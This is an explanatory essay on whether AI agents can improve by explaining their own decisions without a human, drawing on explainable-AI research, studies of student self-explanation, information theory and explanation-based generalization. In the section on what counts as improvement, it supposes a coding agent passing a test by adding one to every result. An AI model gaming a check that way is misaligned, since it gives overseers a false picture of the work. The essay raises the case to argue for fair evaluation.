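# Can an AI agent improve by explaining its decisions to itself, with no human in the loop?

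## What does it mean for an agent to explain its decisions to itself?

Explainable AI is the branch of AI research that tries to make computer systems' decisions understandable. The explanations have nearly always been meant for people, such as a doctor who wants to know why a program flagged a scan. A smaller line of work studies explanations with no human reader. The AI system produces a self-explanation, which is an account of why it made a decision or why the decision failed, and uses it to correct its own behaviour.

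### Agents, models and training

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) defines an AI agent as a system that makes plans to reach goals, carries out multi-step tasks with uncertain outcomes, and interacts with its environment, for instance by creating files or acting on the web. It does so "with little to no human oversight". Some agents steer robots or play games. Many of the newer ones are built around a large language model, a program that has learned from large amounts of text to produce text.

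A language model is a neural network, and its weights are the numbers that set the strength of the connections inside it. Training repeatedly adjusts the weights to improve the model's outputs. After training, the weights usually stay fixed, and the model is called frozen. A frozen model can draw only on its weights and its context, which is the text it can process at one time. The context includes the user's request, the output of any tools, and the text the model has produced so far. It has a limited length, and its contents are lost when the session ends unless a program saves them.

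Fine-tuning is training a finished model on additional data, often to fit it to a particular task. In reinforcement learning, a system acts and receives a reward, which is a number that is higher for better results. Training then changes the system to make well-rewarded behaviour more likely.

Ordinary code surrounds the model. *SIA* (2026), a paper on self-improving agents, calls this fixed part the scaffold and lists its main pieces: a fixed text that frames the task, code that passes the model's requests to tools, and code that picks the final answer out of the model's output. An agent can therefore change through its scaffold while its weights stay the same. A grader, which in *SIA* is a deterministic checking program, computes the reward.

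### Explanation, justification and faithfulness

The standard vocabulary for explanations assumes a human listener. *Explainability in Human-Agent Systems* (Rosenfeld and Richardson, 2019) distinguishes interpretations from explanations. An interpretation represents the logic of the agent's learned decision procedure, for example as a list of the inputs that mattered most. An explanation is what the human user comes to understand about that procedure with the interpretation's help, so two users can study the same interpretation and end up with different explanations.

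In their scheme, an interpretation is faithful to the degree that its logic matches the logic in L. A justification argues that the decision was correct, and it need not have any connection to how the agent reached it. They cite text classifiers that relied on a document's heading and ignored its content. Suppose such a classifier files a document correctly, and a second program defends the choice by pointing to what the document discusses. The defence may be an excellent justification, but it is unfaithful because the classifier never used the content.

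Under Rosenfeld and Richardson's definition, an agent with no user cannot explain anything, because the understanding has to occur in a person. They accept something close to this, arguing that a robot with full control of itself needs no explainability, particularly when the reason for its decision is obvious. They argue that a robot under full human control doesn't need it either.

In *Prediction, Knowledge, and Explainability*, Kearney, Günther and Pilarski (2022) distinguish two kinds of explanation by their audience. Introspective explanation is "how an agent analyses and evaluates its own internal signals and decisions". Exteroceptive explanation communicates those signals to other agents or to people. They hold that an agent must explain decisions to itself before it explains them to others. The agents they discuss learn many small numerical predictions about their own sensor readings.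 Such an agent explains introspectively when it tracks how much one of its predictions varies and weighs that uncertainty in choosing an action. In an example of exteroceptive explanation, researchers turned a robotic arm's predictions of motor torque into vibrations on the arm of the person controlling it.

Neither case involves language, and the uncertainty estimate arguably doesn't explain much. It measures how far the agent should trust a prediction, but doesn't explain why the agent made that prediction. Introspective explanation is therefore a wider category than self-explanation, which must include some account of why.

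Engineers of self-managing systems use a further set of "self-" terms whose meanings overlap confusingly. Beyer, Wisy and Tomforde (2026) reviewed 105 studies to sort them out in *Self-Explainability in Self-Adaptive and Self-Organising Systems*. They define self-explainability as the ability to generate and output explanations of behaviour at runtime. An explanation must identify the features of the situation that led to the behaviour, at least one reason for it, and the steps that made up the behaviour. Only 24 of the studies met this definition, and many of those described concepts with little or no working implementation. "Self" here means that the system produces the explanation, usually still for a person.

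Beyer and colleagues distinguish self-explanation from three related terms. A self-aware system gathers knowledge about itself and its surroundings, mainly for its own use, so that it can reason about its own behaviour. Self-reflection is nearly the same but puts more emphasis on improvement, especially in situations the designers did not foresee. Self-diagnosis means finding faults, with or without explaining them. For example, a car that detects a dead sensor has diagnosed itself. It has explained itself only if it also produces a reason for the failure, and it has reflected only if it uses what it found to change how it drives.

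Self-explanation takes its content from self-explainability and its audience, the agent itself, from self-awareness. One framework in the review, by Fey and colleagues, treats an explanation as an update to the recipient's knowledge base, where the recipient may be another system or a subsystem. Under this definition, an agent can explain something to itself without paradox, because one part can write an account and another part can store it and act on it later.

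### The loop in five steps

Working agents already run in loops. The documentation for Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, describes a repeating cycle of gathering context, taking action and verifying results, according to *From Deliberately Constructed Systemic Representations of the World of Activity to Dialogue* (2026). This cycle doesn't include explanation, so an agent can find that a result is wrong and try something else without giving a reason for the failure. To learn from self-explanation, an agent needs a loop with five steps: act, explain, judge, revise and retain.

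Suppose a coding agent has to write a function that counts the working days between two dates. The project includes a test that checks whether the function returns five for Monday to Friday of the same week.

1. Act. The agent writes the function and runs the test. The function returns four, and the test fails.
2. Explain. The agent writes down a reason: the loop stops one day early, because the programming language leaves out the last value of a range, so the function never counts Friday.
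3. Judge. A critic assesses the explanation. The critic may be the same model with different instructions, a second model, or an ordinary program. Here a rival explanation also fits the evidence, namely that the function treats Friday as part of the weekend. Running it from Monday to Wednesday separates the two. A loop that stops early returns two, and a mistake about Fridays would leave the correct answer of three.
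4. Revise. The function returns two, so the agent extends the loop to include the end date. The test passes.
5. Retain. The agent saves something for later use, perhaps a note that date intervals in this project include both ends.

The failed test is outside feedback, meaning information about success that the agent did not generate. Without it, the agent would have had to notice the missing Friday by rereading its own code. Feedback can also come only partly from outside. If the agent had written the test itself, the result of running it would still come from outside, but the expected answer of five would come from the agent and could be wrong.

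The explanation in step 2 is about the program, and it doesn't cover why the agent wrote a loop that stops early. The agent may have reproduced a common pattern from its training data, or it may never have opened the project's documentation, which stated the rule about intervals. An explanation of the agent's decision can be unfaithful even when the diagnosis of the code is correct. The diagnosis leads to a repaired line, while explaining the decision might lead the agent to read the documentation before it starts the next task.

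### Where the agent keeps a change

A lesson can end up in the current answer, in stored notes or in the weights. In the example, the current answer is the repaired function, and the stored note is the sentence about intervals. Getting the lesson into the weights would require fine-tuning the model on a record of the episode, so that it became more likely to handle date ranges correctly without the note.

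These places differ in how long a change lasts and how many tasks it affects. A repaired answer helps with one task. A stored note can outlive the task, but it affects a frozen model only when the scaffold puts it back into the context, so the agent must also retrieve the right note at the right moment. *Beyond Individual Intelligence* (2026), a survey of multi-agent language-model systems, says that changes to an agent's instructions are easy to read and avoid catastrophic forgetting, the loss of old skills when a network trains on new material. It adds that their effect is limited by the context length and the underlying model's abilities. A change to the weights needs no retrieval and can affect every later task, including tasks it was never meant for. It is much harder to inspect, since no single number in the network corresponds to the rule about Fridays.

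Gao, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Self-Evolving Agents*, put the general case in one line:

$$f(\Pi, \tau, r) = \Pi'$$

Here $\Pi$ is the whole agent system, including its models, context, tools and the code that connects them. $\tau$ is the record of what the agent observed and did, and $r$ is feedback from the environment or from an internal signal such as the agent's own confidence. The rule $f$ takes all three and produces a changed agent, $\Pi'$. Gao and colleagues count a system as self-evolving only if the change persists and alters later behaviour. The repaired function alone would not qualify, because the agent that wrote it has not changed. *CoEvolve* (2026) also describes adaptation as happening in components that persist from one task to the next.

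Self-explanation is one way $f$ can turn a record and some feedback into a better agent, so the formula has no separate symbol for it. Reinforcement learning is another way, and it can work from rewards alone, without an account of why anything succeeded. The practical question is whether $f$ works better when it includes an explanation than when it doesn't.

### Hybrid and fully autonomous agents

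An agent's autonomy is separate from its ability. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines autonomy as the extent to which developers design an agent to operate without its user's involvement, and grades it by the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. A simple agent that runs unattended in the background has more autonomy than a very capable one that must consult its user before every action.

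A hybrid agent has a person in its loop at one or more of the five steps. An engineer might explain the failed test to the coding agent, decide between the two accounts of the missing Friday, or approve the note before the agent saves it. A fully autonomous agent runs every step itself once someone has started it. It still counts as fully autonomous if a person only watches, because that person performs none of the steps. Feng and colleagues allow the "user" to be another AI system, but here a second model acting as approver does not make an agent hybrid, because no person takes part.

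Jonker, Cavalcante Siebert and Murukannaiah (2024), in *Reflective Hybrid Intelligence for Meaningful Human Control in Decision-Support Systems*, also use "hybrid" for a human and an AI together, and they too assign the work step by step. They start from an older control loop for self-managing software, which monitors, analyses, plans and executes using a shared store of knowledge. Its designers meant it to relieve people of direct management, but Jonker and colleagues put people back in. Either the human or the AI may notice a problem, they explain it to each other during analysis, and the human makes the final decision on any change to the system. The phrase "human in the loop" can be narrower. In the glossary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), it covers only arrangements in which people review and approve actions before the system carries them out, which would leave out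 an engineer who explains a failure afterwards.

"Hybrid" has an unrelated meaning in robotics and software design, where it describes an architecture that combines reactive control, such as immediately swerving away from an obstacle, with slower, deliberate planning. An agent of that type may involve no human at all.

Even a fully autonomous agent is influenced by the people who chose its model's training data and built its grader. The coding agent benefits from an engineer's knowledge every time the working-days test fails, even if the engineer wrote the test a year ago and has since left the company. An experiment can therefore have no human in the loop and still depend heavily on outside feedback. Gao and colleagues describe evolution with no human intervention as "an aspirational goal rather than the current norm".

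### What would count as improvement

Under Gao and colleagues' definition, the agent must change itself with the aim of performing better in future, but it need not succeed. A passing test is weak evidence that performance has improved. For example, the coding agent could have passed by adding one to every result. Monday to Friday would then give five, as the test requires, but Monday to Sunday would wrongly give six.

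The gain therefore has to appear on tasks the agent has not seen. Researchers worry about data contamination, in which benchmark questions leak into a model's training data and inflate its scores. An agent that keeps notes can contaminate its own evaluation in the same way. If it stores the solution to a problem and is then given that problem again, a higher score shows little more than that its memory works. For the same reason, a procedure for explaining and revising single answers has to work across a set of new tasks.

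A fair test compares an agent that explains its decisions with one that doesn't but has the same amount of computation, as well as the same feedback, and can use both for further attempts. Language models often do better when they use more computation on a problem, an effect known as inference-time scaling. Explaining, judging and revising all use extra computation, so an agent that explains can beat one that answers once even if the explanations themselves don't help.

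An agent that explains its failures before retrying should be compared with one that simply retries. Suppose an agent solves 40% of tasks on any one try, a second try is independent of the first, and a reliable test identifies correct answers. Two tries without explanations then solve $1 - 0.6^2 = 64\%$ of the tasks. If another agent tries once, writes an explanation of each failure, and reaches 60% after a second try, it gains 20 percentage points over a single attempt but does four points worse than plain repetition, even before counting the compute used to write the explanations. Real second tries are rarely independent, since a model tends to repeat its mistakes, so plain repetition would usually solve less than 64%. Experimenters have to measure the actual figure by running the agent without explanations.

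## Why would an agent with no human listener need explanations?

One common view is that it wouldn't. Rosenfeld and Richardson hold that the need for explanations depends on how closely the agent cooperates with a person, and that a robot in full control of itself needs no explainability. The need is critical when the agent exists to support someone's work, as with a tutoring program whose hints have to make sense to a pupil.

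Most of Rosenfeld and Richardson's reasons for making a system explainable involve a person. Explanations help users decide whether to accept a decision, build their trust, and show regulators that a system is fair. But explanations also help with debugging, particularly with checking a system in situations its designers never considered, and the debugger doesn't have to be human. Their conclusion about agents without users follows from their definition of explainability, which is based on a human user's understanding.

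They go further in suggesting that a medical diagnosis system might work at peak efficiency as a black box, and that explanations would then serve researchers who hope to learn some medicine from it. Whether performance is independent of explanation is an empirical question. The claim would be false of any agent that makes fewer mistakes because it works out why it made earlier ones.

The social view of explanation is still current. *Explainability Framework for Policy-Aware Autonomous Agents* (2026) treats an explanation as a conversation, so the person receiving it decides whether it is good enough. The paper follows Hilton (1990), who called working out an event's cause "causal attribution" and reserved "explanation" for when one party passes that cause on to another. Readers who prefer that usage can take "self-explanation" to mean an agent's causal attribution about its own decisions.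 Either way, evidence is still needed that doing this improves what the agent does next.

### Predictions that an agent can't take at face value

Kearney and colleagues argue that an agent must judge which of its predictions to rely on before it can commit to a decision, let alone rationalise that decision to anyone else. An agent in use for long enough will meet circumstances that its designers did not foresee. It has to choose an action from the information it has, including its own predictions, which vary in quality. A poor prediction can lead to a catastrophic error that neither the agent nor its designer notices straight away.

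The predictions in question are general value functions. Each one forecasts how much of some signal the agent will receive in future, and three choices specify it. The signal can be anything the agent can measure. The policy is the behaviour that the forecast assumes. The discount, $\gamma$, is here a number between 0 and 1 that sets how far ahead the forecast looks. Together they define the return, which is the sum of all future signals with later ones counting for less:

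$$G_t = \sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \gamma^k C_{t+k+1}$$

$C_{t+1}$ is the signal one step from now, $C_{t+2}$ the signal after that, and so on. The value of an observation is the return the agent should expect after making it.

Kearney and colleagues give the example of predicting whether an agent will bump into something if it keeps walking forwards. The signal could be 1 on a collision and 0 otherwise, with a policy of walking straight ahead and a discount of 0.9. If the agent hits a wall on the third step, the return is $0.9^2 = 0.81$. If it hits the wall on the tenth step, the return is $0.9^9$, or about 0.39. A higher return therefore means a nearer obstacle, and the agent can learn to predict the return from its own bumper, without a person labelling anything.

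The agent can't wait for the whole future to arrive before it corrects a forecast. Temporal-difference learning corrects each estimate with the help of the next one. The temporal-difference error compares the old estimate, $v(o_t)$, with the signal that arrived plus the discounted new estimate:

$$\delta = C_{t+1} + \gamma\, v(o_{t+1}) - v(o_t)$$

Suppose the signal is 1, the discount is 0.9, and the current and next estimates are both 8. The error is $1 + 0.9 \times 8 - 8 = 0.2$, so the old estimate was slightly too low. The agent then moves the estimate by a fraction of the error, called the step size. With a step size of 0.1 and a single weight holding the estimate, 8 becomes 8.02. If the signal stays at 1 forever, the true return is $1/(1-0.9) = 10$, and many such corrections will move the estimate towards it.

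When it acts, though, the agent sees only the 8. That number looks the same whether the estimate has been stable for a million steps or the agent began learning a minute ago. The agent learns from the error, but designers often leave it out of the information the agent uses to make decisions. The weights may not help either. When an estimate is a weighted sum of sensor readings, each weight shows how much its sensor contributed, but many systems transform the readings non-linearly first, and the weights then no longer show this. The signal, policy and discount define what the prediction is about, but the agent can't tell from them why the estimate is 8 or whether it is accurate.

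Kearney and colleagues' remedy is to feed measurements of the agent's own learning, such as the variance of its estimates, back to it as further observations. For example, a delivery robot might predict a delay of seven seconds in one corridor and eight in another. If the first prediction is very uncertain and the second is not, a robot with a tight deadline should take the second corridor. But a prediction can be uncertain because it cannot be learned or because it is new, so they suggest that the agent also track how much it is learning. It can then treat learning progress as an extra reward and go where it stands to learn the most.

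Another measurement, unexpected demon error, is meant to measure the agent's surprise. A "demon" is a nickname for a single learned prediction. The measurement filters out errors from ordinary learning and random noise, so a high value suggests that something has changed in the environment or in the agent's own body. If a robot's wheel came loose, for example, its predictions about movement would fail in an unfamiliar way, and it could stop driving.

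The agent can also monitor its step sizes. Some algorithms learn these instead of leaving them to the designer, and the learned values carry information about the inputs. Researchers have used them to detect failing sensors, so an agent that monitored them could stop relying on a sensor once their pattern changed.

Kearney and colleagues' paper is a perspective piece with no new experiments. It draws on earlier work, some of it with people who used predictive prostheses, but doesn't compare an agent that reads these signals with an otherwise identical agent that doesn't. The claim that an agent "must" explain decisions to itself is also stronger than their argument supports. A simple agent can act on raw estimates without checking them, though it will act badly when they are wrong.

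Most of these signals also fall short of explanation. Surprise can alert the agent to a problem, but neither surprise nor variance gives a reason for it. Step sizes come closest, since they can identify one input as the source of trouble. In the vocabulary of self-managing systems, most of this is self-awareness and self-diagnosis. The signals do have an advantage over a written account. The agent computes them from its own learning process, so they can be imprecise, but they can't be a plausible description of a process that never took place. The argument gives an agent good reason to monitor itself, but a case for explanation must also show why knowing that a prediction is bad isn't enough.

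### Learning as a search for causes

Thórisson (2021), in *The 'Explanation Hypothesis' in General Self-Supervised Learning*, claims that an agent can't learn on its own across many kinds of task without generating explanations. By "self-supervised" he means learning without a teacher or any other aid tailored to the learner, though machine-learning researchers more often use the word for training on unlabelled data. He contrasts his view with the view that explanation is social, and he doesn't address explanations given to other people.

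The hypothesis has three components. A good explanation must refer to relations, especially causal ones, between the parts of a thing and between that thing and its surroundings. Learning about something new requires a kind of bootstrapping, in which the learner makes rough first guesses and then improves them by reasoning. The learner must also be able to inspect what it knows, and how it came to know it, as separate items. Thórisson calls this reification, which means making something implicit explicit.

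The argument that connects them starts from the premise that the world is far too large for any learner to enumerate. When the learner meets something new, it has to form hypotheses from what it already knows. Nobody could have worked out in advance which knowledge would be relevant, so the learner has to do that on the spot, by asking what would explain what it sees. Philosophers call this abduction, or inference to the best explanation. The coding agent whose function missed Friday used abduction when it guessed that the loop stopped a day early.

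Many of the hypotheses will be wrong, and some will conflict. To make progress, the learner must reduce those conflicts over time, so it needs arguments for preferring one hypothesis to another. Choosing between rival hypotheses is also abduction, as when the coding agent had to decide between a short loop and a mistake about Fridays. Thórisson calls a coherent set of such arguments an explanation. He adds that a learner may also need to compare its methods of explaining, since some will be better than others.

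A learner needs to know causes to achieve its goals. Thórisson gives the example that flamingos are pink because of what they eat, which a learner can test by changing the birds' diet. A correlation between pink birds and certain lakes wouldn't show it what to change. Similarly, an agent that knows only that its function fails on some dates can avoid those dates but can't repair the function.

Thórisson considers seven objections. Four of them dispute his definitions of argument, knowledge, learning and reasoning, and he answers that he uses the words in fairly standard ways. The others are more interesting:

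- An agent might learn generally without reasoning at all. He replies that any learner must revise particular pieces of its knowledge in the light of evidence, and that whatever mechanism does this is the functional equivalent of reasoning.
- The hypothesis seems to require a "language of thought", an inner language for which there is little empirical support. He replies that it requires this only in the loosest sense, where operations on knowledge follow some rules.
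- Animals and neural networks learn without anything that looks like explanation. He replies that a rabbit does use explanatory processes to get through its day, although it can't report them. Neural networks, he argues, don't learn cumulatively, because their training happens in one session and then stops.

These replies protect the hypothesis but weaken it. If explaining includes any mechanism that weighs evidence between alternatives, the hypothesis is probably true, but an agent could satisfy it without ever producing an account of why it did something. The rabbit looks like a counterexample if an explanation has to be a causal account that the learner can inspect and use elsewhere. An engineer deciding whether to add a written explanation step to an agent needs the narrower claim, in which explanations are causal accounts, but the argument mainly supports the broader one.

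The reply about neural networks is also dated. Most language models in use still have frozen weights, but the agents built around them keep notes from one task to the next. These notes are the sort of discrete items Thórisson wanted, since a program can inspect, compare or delete them one at a time. Experiments are needed to show whether agents do this well. Thórisson reports none that removes explanation from a learner and measures how much its performance drops, and he leaves the empirical foundations to future research.

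### A model of the agent's own decisions

To explain its decisions, an agent needs some record of how it makes them. Miller (2018), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, proposes that such an agent should have a model of its own decision making, separate from the machinery that makes the decisions. He had human listeners in mind and calls explainable AI a problem of human-agent interaction, but the proposal doesn't depend on who is listening.

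Miller gives the example of a program that sorts pictures of insects and spiders, and a person who asks why it put a picture in one group and not another. The algorithm that produced the answer is a poor tool for explaining it, so Miller would place a simpler, more abstract model alongside it to record when the program detected certain properties and when it settled on a category. A question such as how the program knows that spiders have eight legs is about what it learned earlier, so answering it requires a further part of the model that covers learning.

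The coding agent could use the same kind of record. A log of the files it opened before writing the function would show that it never read the documentation on date intervals, which it could not discover by rereading the faulty loop. Miller accepts, however, that the model of self may only approximate the real process, so an agent that consults it could be wrong about itself, as people can be wrong about their own reasons.

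Miller's survey of the social sciences also found that people usually ask why one thing happened instead of another, rather than asking for a full explanation. Following the philosopher Peter Lipton, he argues that this contrastive question is usually easier to answer. To explain why a picture shows a beetle and not a spider, it's enough to mention the six legs, without describing the wings and eyes. This helps the case for self-explanation because a failed test gives the agent such a contrast, between the expected answer, five, and the actual one, four. The agent needs to find only what made the difference. It doesn't have this help when nothing outside it supplies the expected answer.

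### What happens when people explain things to themselves

Part of the appeal of self-explanation comes from research on students. Miller even calls learning the primary function of explanation. *Self-Explanations* (Chi, Bassok and colleagues, 1989) is the best-known early study. Eight students worked through a physics textbook, then talked aloud as they studied three worked examples on forces. Afterwards they solved 12 problems that resembled the examples and seven harder ones from the book.

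The researchers split the students into two groups of four by how well they solved the problems. The better group averaged 82% correct and the weaker group 46%. While studying, the better students had produced about 16 explanations of the physics per example, against about four for the weaker students. They also remarked that they didn't understand something 9.3 times per example, against 1.1. One instruction was to treat the knot joining three strings as "the body". Three of the four better students, and none of the weaker ones, noticed that they didn't understand this.

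Before the examples, the better and weaker students showed a similar grasp of the theory, with both groups' statements of Newton's laws covering an average of 5.5 out of 12 components. While explaining the examples, the better students expressed an average of three more components and the weaker students 0.25. Explaining was therefore associated with learning something new. But the study is correlational and tiny, and the better students also spent nearly twice as long on each example. Perhaps they explained more because they were stronger or keener.

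Chi, de Leeuw and colleagues (1994), in *Eliciting Self-Explanations Improves Understanding*, prompted 14 pupils aged about 13 or 14 to explain each of 101 sentences on the circulation of the blood after reading it. Ten others read the same text twice without prompts. Scores rose by 32 percentage points in the prompted group and 22 in the unprompted group. On the harder questions, which required pupils to infer things the text did not state, the gains were 22.6 and 12.5 points. Eight of the 14 prompted pupils finished with a fully correct picture of the double loop through heart, lungs and body, compared with two of nine unprompted pupils, excluding one who had it from the start.

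The comparison was not quite fair. Chi and colleagues meant the second reading to equalise study time, but the prompted pupils spent an average of two hours and five minutes on the text, and the others one hour and six minutes. An experimenter also asked the prompted pupils to clarify vague remarks, and at 22 points asked them directly what a part of the system was for. Some of the benefit may have come from the extra hour or from good questions. The researchers also counted only statements that went beyond the text as self-explanations, which excluded paraphrases. Their finding that pupils with more self-explanations learned more therefore partly means that pupils who drew more inferences learned more. By the same rule, an agent's restatement of its own code in English would not count as a self-explanation.

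About a quarter of the pupils' self-explanations were wrong, but this did no visible harm. One pupil believed that blood goes from the lungs straight to the rest of the body, then corrected himself when he read that it returns to the heart first. Chi and colleagues suggest that stating a false belief makes it easier to notice a later conflict with the text. The text was always right, though, so it acted as outside feedback. An agent working alone lacks that feedback unless a test, a tool or a reliable document provides it.

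Later research strengthened the evidence for this benefit. Kiran Bisra and colleagues (2018) pooled 69 comparisons between learners who were prompted to self-explain and learners who were not. They found an average effect (Hedges' $g$) of 0.55, according to The Psychologist, the magazine of the British Psychological Society. Hedges' $g$ is the difference between the two groups' average scores divided by the typical spread of scores. If scores follow a bell curve, the average prompted learner scored higher than about 71% of the comparison group.

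The size of the effect depends on the task and the prompt. Clearing House Unterricht's *Self-explanation as a learning strategy* (2023) reports an effect of 0.79 for studying text, 0.48 for solving problems and 0.36 for studying worked examples. Prompts to develop a concept averaged 0.87, and prompts to justify something averaged 0.42. Metacognitive prompts, which direct learners to their own thinking, averaged only 0.19. They are the nearest human counterpart to Kearney and colleagues' introspection, but three comparisons are too few for a firm conclusion. The figures also come from different experiments, so something other than the prompt may explain the differences.

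When students who explain material to themselves learn more than students who get no explanation, the benefit could come from the act of explaining or from the content of the explanation. LearnLab's *Hausmann Study* raises this confound and reports preliminary results in which ready-made explanations were less effective than ones the students generated. For people, then, some of the value seems to come from producing the explanation.

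The benefit people get from explaining things to themselves may not carry over to a language model. A student who works something out changes their own memory, whereas a frozen model that writes an explanation only adds text to its context, and the same text from another program would have the same effect. If people benefit mostly because explaining reorganises what they know, then the human results are little evidence about frozen models, and somewhat more about models that later train on their own explanations.

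### When explaining makes learning worse

In *The Role of Explanation in Discovery and Generalization*, psychologists Williams and Lombrozo propose that explaining helps because people who try to explain something look for a pattern that covers it along with other cases. This habit helps them generalise when a broad pattern exists, but it should hurt when the pattern has exceptions.

Explaining can hinder learning when a pattern has exceptions, as Williams, Lombrozo and Rehder found in *The Hazards of Explanation* (2013). In two experiments, people learned to sort items into categories, with material about both artefacts and social life. The harm came from the way explaining encouraged them to seek broad patterns. That same tendency makes explanation useful, so trying harder to explain well wouldn't obviously remove the harm.

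The bias appears early in life. Walker, Lombrozo and colleagues, in *Explaining Constrains Causal Learning in Childhood*, showed 114 five-year-olds evidence that fitted two hypotheses. Some children had to explain each observation and the others only had to report it, so both groups had to pay attention and speak. The explainers were more likely to favour the hypothesis that covered more of the observations. In another experiment, the explainers favoured the hypothesis that agreed with what they already believed.

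An agent that shared these tendencies would be prone to applying a lesson from one failure to cases where it doesn't hold. After repairing its function, the coding agent saved a note that date intervals in the project include both ends. Suppose the project also handles hotel bookings, where the last date is the day of departure and the guest doesn't pay for that night. The note is a sensible generalisation from one failure, but following it would lead the agent to overcharge every guest by a night. An agent that had fixed the function without drawing a general lesson would have left the bookings alone.

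### The argument in four premises

The case for an agent that improves by explaining its decisions to itself, with nobody listening, comes down to four premises.

1. Explaining yields something usable that acting alone did not. The coding agent already had a failed test and could simply have tried again, so its explanation has to add something, such as a shorter list of repairs worth trying. Thórisson's argument mainly supports this premise.

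2. The explanation is accurate enough. How accurate that is depends on its use. A correct diagnosis of the loop is enough to repair one function, but may not be enough to prevent similar mistakes elsewhere. Perfect accuracy may not be necessary, since Miller cites research in which people improved their understanding by trying to explain something and failing.

3. The agent can tell better from worse. It has to reject bad explanations and bad revisions, including those it has just produced. People find this difficult without help. Yan (2021) pooled 26 studies of students who assessed their own work, and found an effect on academic performance of 0.66 when other people also gave them explicit feedback and 0.21 when they didn't.

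4. The agent keeps the lesson and applies it. Students' gains may fade here. Rittle-Johnson, Durkin and Loehr (2017), in *Promoting self-explanation to improve mathematics learning*, found small to moderate improvements on tests given immediately, but much more limited evidence that students retained the knowledge after a delay. An agent with stored notes won't forget them in the same way, but it can fail to retrieve the right one or apply it where it doesn't belong.

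The argument needs all four premises. If each held in 80% of cases, independently of the others, all four would hold together in $0.8^4$, or about 41%, of cases. Inaccurate explanations matter less, however, when the agent reliably rejects them, as Chi and colleagues' pupils did with the help of a correct textbook. But a false explanation that the agent accepts and stores is worse than no explanation, because the agent will apply it to tasks it would otherwise have got right.

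## Can an explanation teach an agent anything it did not already know?

The first of these premises, that explaining yields something usable, faces an objection from information theory. A frozen model computes its explanation from its weights and its context. If neither contains evidence about the right answer, the explanation can't either, however long or persuasive it is.

Suppose the coding agent hasn't run a test yet, half of all projects count the last day of a date interval, and nothing in the request, the files or the model's training indicates whether this project does. The agent could write equally fluent arguments for and against counting the last day, but its odds of choosing correctly would still be even.

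### The data processing inequality

Mutual information, $I(X;Y)$, is the average amount by which knowing $Y$ reduces uncertainty about $X$. One bit settles a question with two equally likely answers. The data processing inequality covers any $Z$ that a system computes from $Y$, perhaps with some random choices along the way, but with no other access to $X$:

$$I(X;Z) \le I(X;Y)$$

Here $X$ is the right answer, $Y$ is everything in the agent's weights and context, and $Z$ is the explanation. The coding agent starts with zero bits of information about the project's convention, so its explanation contains none either. The test supplies the missing bit, because it passes only if the code returns five for Monday to Friday.

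Training on self-generated text doesn't escape the inequality. *When Updating Stops Being Learning* (2026) applies it to a model that repeatedly writes its own training data. With $P_t$ for the model's weights at round $t$, $Q_t$ for the data it generates from them, and $X$ for the ability it is trying to acquire, the argument runs:

$$I(P_{t+1};X) \le I(P_t, Q_t;X) = I(P_t;X)$$

The inequality holds because the new weights depend only on the old weights and the generated data. The generated data contain no information about $X$ beyond what the old weights contained, which gives the equality. The result applies to any such loop, whether the model trains on answers or on explanations of them, as long as no information enters from outside. External data or a check against the true answer violates this condition.

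### Information an agent has but can't use

The inequality is a theorem, but it doesn't account for the work needed to extract information. The rules of chess determine the best move in every position, so anyone who knows the rules has, in this sense, complete information about chess, but may still play badly.

*Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) casts doubt on self-improvement in language models but draws the same distinction. More computation can improve access to the information in a system's inputs, but only new observations can add to that information.

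The objection is therefore strongest for facts that don't follow from anything the agent has, such as a project's convention or a patient's blood pressure this morning. It is much weaker for consequences of information the agent already has. For example, an agent that has a function's code can work out whether the function returns four or five for a given pair of dates by tracing the loop step by step, without running it.

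A language model also does a roughly fixed amount of calculation for each word or part of a word it produces. Writing out an explanation, like writing out any other useful working, lets it do more calculation and store intermediate results.

### Learning from a single explained example

Researchers in symbolic AI, which represents knowledge as explicit facts and rules, faced this problem in the 1980s. Most learning programs of the time compared many examples to find common features. *Explanation-Based Generalization* (Mitchell, Keller and Kedar-Cabelli, 1986) described how a program could learn a general rule from one example. The program must "explain to itself" why the example belongs to the concept it is learning, and it uses the explanation to identify the details that matter.

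In one of their cases, a program learns when it is safe to stack one object on another. It starts with four things:

- A goal concept: it is safe to stack $x$ on $y$ if $y$ isn't fragile, or if $x$ is lighter than $y$.
- An example: a red box with a volume of 1 and a density of 0.1 sits safely on a blue end table.
- A domain theory: weight is volume times density, an end table weighs 5 by default, and the object with the smaller weight is lighter.
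- A restriction on the final rule, which may use only features that are easy to check, such as volume and density.

The program first proves that the example is safe. The box weighs $1 \times 0.1 = 0.1$, the table weighs 5, so the box is lighter and the stack is safe. The colours play no part in the proof, so the program drops them. It then works backwards through the proof and replaces the particular numbers with the conditions that each step needs. The volume doesn't have to be 1, and the density doesn't have to be 0.1, as long as their product is less than 5:

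$$\text{volume}(x) \times \text{density}(x) < 5 \ \text{ and } \ y \text{ is an end table} \ \Rightarrow \ \text{safe to stack } x \text{ on } y$$

A new box with a volume of 20 and a density of 0.2 weighs 4, so the program can approve it with one multiplication. A program that only compared examples would have had to test a huge number of simpler features before it tried multiplying two of them.

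An explanation in this method is a proof, so it is only as reliable as the domain theory. If end tables actually weighed 3, the program would learn a false rule from a valid proof. The proof is also a justification. It shows why the stack is safe, not how the program decided anything. But researchers also applied the method to programs' own decisions. LEX2, a program that solved integrals, worked out why moving a constant outside the integral had led to a solution, and learned from this when to try that step again.

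Mitchell and colleagues accept that their method produces no truly new knowledge, but they call that description "somewhat misleading", since chess strategy also follows from the rules and learning it is not trivial. Chess is also a difficult case for their method, because a proof from the rules alone that an opening move leads to at least a draw would be far too long for anyone to complete. People rely instead on approximations, such as the idea that a king surrounded by friendly pieces is safe. These make explanation feasible but are sometimes false, and Mitchell and colleagues leave open how a program could tell when to trust one.

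### Two kinds of learning

In *Learning at the Knowledge Level*, Dietterich (1986) distinguished getting better at using knowledge from acquiring more of it. He used Allen Newell's idea of describing a system by what it knows rather than how it works. Under this description, a system that knows some facts also knows everything that follows from them.

LEX, the predecessor of LEX2, could in principle solve any solvable integral from the start by trying every sequence of operations. Practice made it faster but didn't add to the integrals it could in principle solve. Dietterich calls this symbol-level learning. Knowledge-level learning happens when a system gains knowledge that didn't follow from what it already had. For example, if a database holds the rule that all men are mortal and a user adds that Homer is a man, the database can now answer whether Homer is mortal, which it couldn't do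 before.

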